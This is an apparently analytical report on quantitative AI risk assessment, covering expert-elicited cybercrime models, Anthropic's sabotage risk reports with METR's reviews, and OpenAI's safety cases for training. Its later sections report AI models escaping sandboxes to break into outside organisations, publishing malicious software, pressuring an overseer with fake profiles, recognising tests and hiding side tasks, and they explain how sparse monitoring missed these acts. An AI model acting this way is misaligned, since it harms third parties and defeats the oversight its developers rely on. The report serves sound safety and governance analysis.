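Nobody has data on how many more gangs would take up ransomware if an AI system solved a given Cybench task. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts for estimates, as nuclear engineers do when they lack failure records. Nine of the 43 people they approached agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 judgements to answer in full.

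For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online meeting moderated by experienced forecasters and revised their answers.

A computer turned each answer into a probability distribution. It then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave three factors unchanged and another thinks it will triple each of them. Their overall estimates are 1 and 27 times the original risk, for an average of 14. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 8.

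This process takes weeks or months, so the nine experts worked on only one model. To estimate the effect of AI in the other eight, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to play five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. For quantities such as the number of gangs or the size of the loss, their estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the factors. If three factors were each estimated 70 per cent too low, the total would be about 3 per cent of the correct figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In the actual comparison, the human experts'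 estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimates.

The human experts' answers also produced a very skewed distribution. The average increase in risk was larger than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values determined much of it. The error bars in the published charts cover only the middle half of the results, so a reader who took them for the usual 95 per cent range would think the estimate far more certain than it is.

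### When AI appears to make crime less harmful

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest relative increase was for fraudulent emails, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at writing personal messages and collecting information about victims. No single factor explained the increases across all the models. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move up to larger companies.

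In the other two models, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This may be true, but the researchers identified a second cause in how the simulated experts made their estimates. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

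The distribution used for quantities shows how this lowers the result. Its average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose that the loss per attack without AI has a lowest value of $1 million, a best guess of $2 million and a highest value of $21 million, which gives an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million, the average drops to $3 million. The model's expected loss falls by 40 per cent even though the simulated expert's best guess is that AI makes a typical attack worse.

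Murray and colleagues report this problem and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are good enough for comparisons and for judging the direction of change. But the error affects comparisons too, because it lowers the estimates for some scenarios more than others. A security agency that used the nine models to decide which type of crime deserved most attention could neglect espionage because the shape of a range had lowered its risk estimate.

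### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published in April 2025, requires less precise estimates. An assessor places the likelihood of a harmful scenario in one of nine bands and its severity in one of six, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts the pair into one of ten risk levels. Touzet and colleagues report that Wisakanto's team considers bands more suitable for rare or new events with little historical data.

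To choose a likelihood band, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. If these are 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the result is one in 1,000. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, so even a band that spans a factor of ten might not contain the true value.

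Bands also hide differences that matter, which makes them a poor way to compare safeguards, even though they represent uncertainty honestly. Suppose a band runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A safeguard that cut the risk from one in 150 to one in 600 would leave the risk in the same band, and a regulator with a limit of one in 300 could not tell whether the system met that limit.

The method's greater strength is its search for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues have the assessor work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its setting allows it to do and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and considers what the system might do badly as well as what it might do well. This should uncover more paths to harm than SaferAI's selection of nine representative attacks, which favoured types that were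 already common. However, Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming.

### Whether another team would get the same answer

The human and simulated experts reached very different results even though they used the same scenario, starting figures and formula. Two independent teams would probably differ more, because each would also choose its own scenarios, steps and data. Older industries have this problem too. Published failure rates for chlorine tanks, for example, vary widely.

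The experts' wide disagreement would matter less if some of them had a record of being right. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, the truth falls inside their 90 per cent ranges nine times out of ten. Nobody can check this for the nine cybersecurity experts, because they estimated how AI capabilities affect crime, which no one has measured.

Murray and colleagues used a weaker test, which was whether experts far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. A score of 1 would mean they always did, and 0 would mean there was no connection. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts evidently took little account of the chance that their colleagues were right. Even a perfect score would not have shown the group was close to the truth. Some answers also suggested carelessness or misunderstanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure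 without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of task difficulty.

Jackson and colleagues consider whether people with a good general record in forecasting could help. These forecasters sometimes do as well as specialists, but it is unclear whether they would on a question as technical as how a language model changes one step of a cyberattack. Simulating experts with an AI model is cheaper, but the model would then be estimating the danger from AI, and a more capable model might have reasons to bias the answer.

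### Validation without disasters

Participants in the 2026 workshop said validation was among the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can test a flood model against records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the AI catastrophes of most concern have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop did not resolve this problem. People who developed SaferAI's models, Wisakanto's bands and a rival Bayesian network helped write the report, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

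In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to refute than words such as "significantly". Ordinary cybercrime offers some data for testing such predictions. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, someone should re-examine the model. A predicted rise of 2.4 times would be much harder to check, because estimates of losses vary widely between sources and incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As AI tools spread, it will also become difficult to know what crime would have looked like without them.

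Researchers can test parts of a risk model by experiment. They could give one group of novices an AI system and another group only ordinary tools, and compare how many complete a step such as breaking into a practice network. This works best for large effects. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 20 to 50 per cent, they would need about 40 people in each group. For an increase from 20 to 25 per cent, like the one in the ransomware example, they would need about 1,100 in each. They could not run the equivalent experiment with real state hackers and targets, because no ethics committee would approve it.

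Another check is to vary each assumption and see how much the answer changes. If doubling the number of gangs reverses a conclusion, the estimate of that number needs better evidence. Workshop participants also wanted modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise the model when a new AI system or a new kind of attack makes one of them doubtful. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong, because varying its assumptions won't reveal a path to harm that it leaves out.

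Adding detail does not always improve a model, because the number of possible dependencies grows faster than the number of factors. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models ignore these dependencies, although an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Including every dependency would require estimates that nobody has good evidence for. Participants in the workshop preferred several simpler models with different assumptions, much as weather forecasters combine several forecasts.

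### Ranking safeguards and passing a limit

Several imperfect models may produce different estimates of the total loss but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement can be more useful for decisions than an accurate total.

In the ransomware example, a safeguard that removes AI's contribution to breaking in and running the program would return the chance of success to 2 per cent. This would cut the expected loss by a third, from $47.5 million to $31.7 million. A safeguard that instead returns the number of attacks per gang to 50 would cut the loss by a sixth, to $39.6 million. If there are ten times as many gangs than assumed, all these losses would be ten times larger, but the first safeguard would still reduce the loss more.

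The same error would change the answer to a different question, whether the AI system would meet a limit of $100 million if a regulator set one. The original model would put the system well below that limit, at $47.5 million, and the corrected model would put it far above, at $475 million. The NRC drew a similar distinction after the Lewis review of its reactor study.

Rankings can also be wrong when an error affects one safeguard more than another. If the first safeguard makes a company's AI system refuse requests, gangs may switch to a system that anyone can download and modify, and the safeguard would then achieve very little. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, so a modeller comparing safeguards of this kind would have to add the chance that an attacker gets around them.

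Showing that risk is below a limit requires an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Workshop participants thought many current methods gave something closer to a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Nobody knows whether SaferAI's models overestimate or underestimate the total risk. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimate, but also improvements in defence and the developer's own safeguards, which raises it.

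The US Navy avoids this problem when it certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight. Under its SUBSAFE programme, engineers must supply tests, measurements or other facts that someone can verify. They can't use a probabilistic risk assessment for certification because nobody can verify one. Researchers have still used probabilities to study fires in lithium-ion submarine batteries, which were too new to have a record to rely on, and to suggest design changes.

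AI developers can't yet copy the Navy's approach, because they have no equivalent of a hull pressure test. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Until that succeeds, a regulator could still reasonably refuse permission if a risk model with deliberately low inputs puts the loss from ransomware alone above the limit, since the attacks the model omits could only add to the total. A result below the limit would not justify approval, because the low inputs and omitted attacks mean the real loss could be higher.

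## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

SaferAI's risk models produce dollar figures that nobody can yet check. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates risk in words instead. Since October 2025 it has published reports on the chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and until August 2026 it rated that chance "very low". METR, a research organisation, has reviewed three of these assessments. It agreed with the rating each time but found the supporting arguments less and less adequate.

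### The pilot report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company intends to handle catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". For models above a certain capability threshold, it also promised an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The policy did not require a case for Claude Opus 4, which was below the threshold, but Anthropic wrote one for practice.

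Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they did not call *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a safety case because that name might imply that they were arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance. They wanted to describe the risk as it was. The pilot was therefore an attempt to estimate risk, but it gave no number. Anthropic (2025) explained that its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

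The report covers "sabotage risk", which Anthropic defines as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This leaves out people who deliberately use a model to do harm, and lesser faults such as flattering the user. Anthropic made three main claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
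- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

To support the first claim, Anthropic noted that Opus 4 still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and called software functions that did not exist. For the second, testers gave the model an innocent task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. The evidence for the third claim included an audit of the model's behaviour and trials on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

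Anthropic found these claims reassuring about plans that require long, reliable and hidden work, but less so about a single harmful act, so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe. These include interfering with safety research, planting weaknesses that a later model could exploit, escaping the company's control, and distorting decisions in a government. For each, it assessed how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's monitoring and anything specific to that pathway. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the lead author recalled that his team had ended up defending a few dozen small claims. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

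As in DeepMind's case, one mistake could undermine several claims at once, because a model that was good at deception could fake both its incompetence and its good behaviour. Anthropic considered this possibility for each claim and thought it highly unlikely. One of its better reasons was that earlier Claude models had improved gradually, so Opus 4 would have had to jump from being unreliable to faking unreliability.

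### METR's first review

METR saw an unredacted draft of Anthropic's risk report, interviewed employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the report's conclusion and found the evidence as a whole strong enough to support it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic and METR revised their documents, 9 minor and 3 significant issues remained.

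METR mostly agreed with the second claim, about hiding, but thought Anthropic should have specified how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply. A model might not need written reasoning to act on a simple misaligned impulse, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss the impulse. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4 and did not think it created much risk.

A reviewer who can get a developer to fix problems before publication helps improve the document as well as assessing it. HSE's assessors had a similar effect on offshore safety cases, but HSE could stop a platform from operating, and METR had no such power over Anthropic. The pilot report also came too late to influence any decision about Opus 4. When Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025, the company had already released two newer models that the report did not cover.

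### The same rating for a more capable model

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in versions from February and March 2026, described the risk as "Very low but not negligible". The wording had hardly changed from the pilot, although Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, the skill that Opus 4 had lacked. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the other conclusions. It also told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability.

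METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating but marked one of the four main claims "Uncertain", the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The reviewers thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, a problem known as evaluation awareness that also affected Google DeepMind's case. They had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that the tests might have missed worse cases too.

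METR also objected that Anthropic made few predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave before the company stopped believing that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a figure, Anthropic can treat every new incident as compatible with that belief.

METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. The absence of surprising abilities is better evidence than the absence of incidents, because many users were trying to get as much as possible out of the model. If the model had been in use for five weeks without a major incident, the rule used for the gas tanks would exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only incident rates above about 30 a year (3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a week). Successful sabotage might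 also cause no visible incident for years, since by definition it contributes to a later catastrophe.

A developer has neither observation when deciding whether to release a model. METR's agreement therefore shows that the rating was probably right for Opus 4.6, but not that Anthropic could have established this before release.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the reports that the company plans to publish every three to six months. The section covers AI systems that can do research and development (R&D) by themselves, which could greatly speed up progress in dangerous technologies, including AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and treated this as an early indicator for other fields.

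Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer hard enough to measure improvement, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would still have chosen this answer. At best, the survey therefore supports an upper bound of 50 per cent, which is not a very low probability.

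Five of the employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had not seen signs of strong pressure on the five, although following up only the worrying answers can bias a result. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy.

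METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raised the more basic objection that ruling out full automation does not rule out the harm. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI research enough to be dangerous. DeepMind's case had a similar gap, since it showed at most that its models lacked the stealth for one route to severe harm.

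METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research after months of public use, and METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such work. This verdict is unusual for a review, and it is helpful because it separates whether the risk is low from whether the developer has shown that it is.

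Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, so it deserves credit for letting a critical one appear. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. In future reviews, METR hopes to limit such rights to the removal of sensitive information. It has also begun writing its own assessments, starting with the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

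### What the new scaling policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It made risk reports a regular duty, added a published plan for safety work and set out procedures for external review. It also separated what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do on its own. An appendix covers how competitors' behaviour affects Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework".

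In its older policy, Anthropic promised to stop if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new reports therefore describe a level of risk, but a bad rating does not automatically stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

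This could make the ratings more honest, just as German banks' estimates were more honest when they did not determine capital requirements. But a rating with no fixed consequence also gives the public less protection, and Anthropic still has commercial reasons to prefer a low one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It welcomes the reports' transparency but notes that they "largely rely on self-reporting".

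Later amendments gave outsiders a little more influence. Version 3.2 authorised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was in force when the company published its next full report in August. The trust did not request a review of the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

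### From "very low" to "low"

The ratings for misalignment show how much can change before the adjective does:

| Report or system card | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
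| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

With the Mythos Preview rating, Anthropic told readers that the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold. A reader may also doubt how firmly the company distinguishes the top two grades, "very low" and "low". The summary of the June system card, a document that accompanies a model's release, at first gave the risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. METR used both terms for Opus 4 in its review of the pilot. Seven weeks after the correction, Anthropic changed "very low" to "low", this time to report a change in its assessment.

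Anthropic's 186-page report of 14 August has the structure of a numerical risk model. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent. It divides this into harm from known faults, unknown faults that appear in many situations, and unknown faults that appear only in particular ones. Each part is the product of the fault's likelihood, the harm it would do and the share of that harm the safeguards would not prevent.

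Anthropic then fills in the risk model with verbal estimates, which can't be multiplied together. For example, it considers unknown faults across many situations "very unlikely" and thinks that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they existed. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. If they did, the lack of evidence for hidden faults would be much less reassuring.

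According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating because of greater uncertainty makes sense, since a small chance that the argument is wrong can account for most of the total risk. Anthropic also reported less confidence in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

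Anthropic revised another rating for a simpler reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic had not applied its filters to contractors' exchanges with its models. When the company discovered this, it retroactively worsened its February rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. As with the chlorine tank, the risk claim relied on evidence of compliance, and the February rating had wrongly assumed that the safeguard was running.

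### Whether the July breaches contradicted the rating

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but the models had access to the real internet. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

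The earliest breach occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for that model still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, as very low.

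The breaches do not contradict the literal wording of the rating, which concerned catastrophes, because they did not cause one. The August report covers threats from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not cybercrime. Anthropic's definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, and Mythos 5 had apparently reasoned that it was still in a simulation. But the same letter quotes Anthropic's finding that the model first "correctly identified" that publishing the package would be an attack if the environment were real. It is hard to tell whether the model made a mistake or committed a misaligned act when it reasoned its way out of that conclusion, so a rating that depends on the answer is difficult to test.

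Another incident fits the "honest mistake" description even less well. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office describes a test by Britain's AISI in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

The breaches did more damage to the argument behind the rating, which relies partly on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour. In August the company argued that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try or plan it many times, and that it would catch at least one attempt and respond. In April it caught none of the three break-ins. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the incidents occurred where Anthropic sampled only 0.2 per cent of activity. If the company chose that sample at random, it had about a 0.6 per cent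 chance of including any of the three. There would have to be about 1,500 break-ins for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (3 ÷ 0.002).

Anthropic may monitor its models' everyday work inside the company more closely than it monitored these tests, and most of its risk pathways concern that work. Still, the incidents are a defeater for any claim that assumes Anthropic would notice. They also show that readers can check specific predictions about monitoring. For example, a prediction that monitors would detect 90 per cent of unauthorised intrusions within a week would have failed in April. Readers can't use one year without a catastrophe to check whether the risk was "very low", because that outcome would be likely whether the risk was one in 20 or one in a million.

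Defining the words used in the ratings would also help. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" only for a probability of 10 per cent or less. With a similar scale, readers could tell whether a change in Anthropic's rating reflected a change in the probability, though the scale would not make Anthropic's judgement more accurate.

### A numerical standard

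Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a much more demanding standard in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). A high-assurance safety case would be a thorough argument that the total existential risk a company poses, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, is very low. He suggested a limit of about 0.25 per cent.

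This is still lenient by the standards of older industries. Spread evenly over ten years, it allows a one in 4,000 chance of an existential catastrophe each year. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a yearly limit of one in ten million, which is 2,500 times stricter, for a far smaller disaster.

Anthropic's ratings don't show whether its models are within even this lenient limit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the unknown faults the company considers "very unlikely" exist, that safeguards would fail to contain them 40 per cent of the time, and that half of those failures would end in an existential catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2 per cent (0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5), just under Greenblatt's limit. If the first figure is instead 2 per cent, which most people would also call very unlikely, the risk is 0.4 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

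Meeting the limit also requires great confidence in the argument. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure that a safety case is right, and who assumes no risk if it is, must also believe that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 20 if the case is wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). METR was "Uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, so it was far less than 95 per cent sure of one of the main claims.

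Greenblatt forecast that companies would probably not produce such safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He meant systems well beyond Opus 4, so the reports so far neither confirm nor refute his forecast, though they give some support to his pessimism. Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than its policy once required, but it has also withdrawn its promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, and it has not published a probability that anyone could compare with his limit.

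## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking exercises in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that it assumed would keep them off the internet. The models got out through weaknesses in shared research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a higher score. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Anthropic began searching its own test records for break-ins. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the incident made OpenAI realise that its safety assumptions had been too weak.

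Some critics thought the press misdescribed the attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the word "rogue" because the models were doing a task OpenAI had set, with access it had given them. If she is right, the escape was easier to foresee. A safety case for the test would have included the claim that the sandbox would hold, and an obvious defeater for that claim was that OpenAI was rewarding the models for breaking into computers.

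### Two pauses in training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. In August OpenAI said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

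On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected". Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

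An auditor visiting in early September could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitor, people to respond to its alerts and a 30-minute rule, but would have learned much less about whether they worked together. A drill that triggered a realistic alert and timed the shutdown might have revealed the problem before a model's behavior did.

### The guidelines of 28 September

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Aviation's standard for software is less demanding than this comparison suggests, since airliner makers do not have to demonstrate how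 often their programs fail.

The documentation should contain evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many details. For alignment, developers should check training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, because rewarding a trick teaches the model to repeat it. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write whatever earns a reward, and its reasoning would no longer help monitors catch misbehaviour.

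For containment, developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach. They should store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they need a system that catches a high proportion of misaligned actions and pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, in Chinese, gives the fullest press account of the approval process. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for weaknesses in its argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Leaders responsible for the run are accountable for its safety case and for the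 response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate it.

The dissent gives someone the job of finding defeaters, and the vetoes let senior leaders act on what the dissenter finds. By contrast, nobody acted on the hazard left open in the Nimrod's safety case.

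The value of having three vetoes depends on how independently the leaders judge. Suppose each has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw. If their judgements are independent, at least one will notice it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same briefing from the training team, the figure could be close to 50 per cent. They also work for the same company, and one of them may be the research leader whose performance review depends on the run, which gives that leader a reason to avoid incidents but also to play down doubtful ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff.

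### Reviews at three stages

The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company reviews a model from training to release. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before it goes to outside users.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it no longer gives frontier models live internet access. Its strongest models regularly try to break out, which tests the barriers. According to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the work stops automatically if a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet anyway. Once employees start using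 a model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. The company says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" review the answer, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. This is weaker than the offshore rule, under which no platform could operate until HSE had accepted its safety case.

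OpenAI has meanwhile made safety cases part of its computer systems. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a service that can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration. It may now be using the term for something less complete, which seems more plausible than its documents having improved so quickly.

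Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safety cases estimate real risk or demonstrate compliance, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case for any training run. Four outside organisations will examine parts of the evidence, but safety researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider their access too narrow. Google DeepMind published a safety case, which allowed reviewers to find 20 defeaters in its argument.

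### Practices and measurements

Many items in the guidelines are practices, and a reviewer can confirm that they were followed without learning how dangerous a training run is. Other items are measurements or would produce them. The table sorts the main items this way.

| Subject | Practice a reviewer can tick off | Result that bears on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Staff checked the training tasks; graders could not see the model's reasoning | How often the model cheats, deceives or recognises a test |
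| Containment | Testers attacked the sandbox; nobody can alter the records | How often they got out, and how long it took |
| Monitoring | A monitor covered the whole run; someone was on call | The share of bad actions it caught, and the time until the run stopped |
| Approval | A colleague wrote a dissent; no senior leader vetoed the run | The dissenter's own assessment of the risk |

A run could pass every check in the middle column and still have alarming results in the right-hand column. But the practices make those results more trustworthy. If the model could edit the records, for example, a low rate of cheating in them would be weak evidence that it rarely cheats.

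OpenAI has published a few results, including a replay of the July attack's records through its new monitoring system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even with September's delay of two and a half hours, staff would have stopped the attack more than a day before the breach. But the engineers who expanded the system knew about the attack, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident. The September escape was a better test, and although the monitor passed it, the procedure for stopping the run failed.

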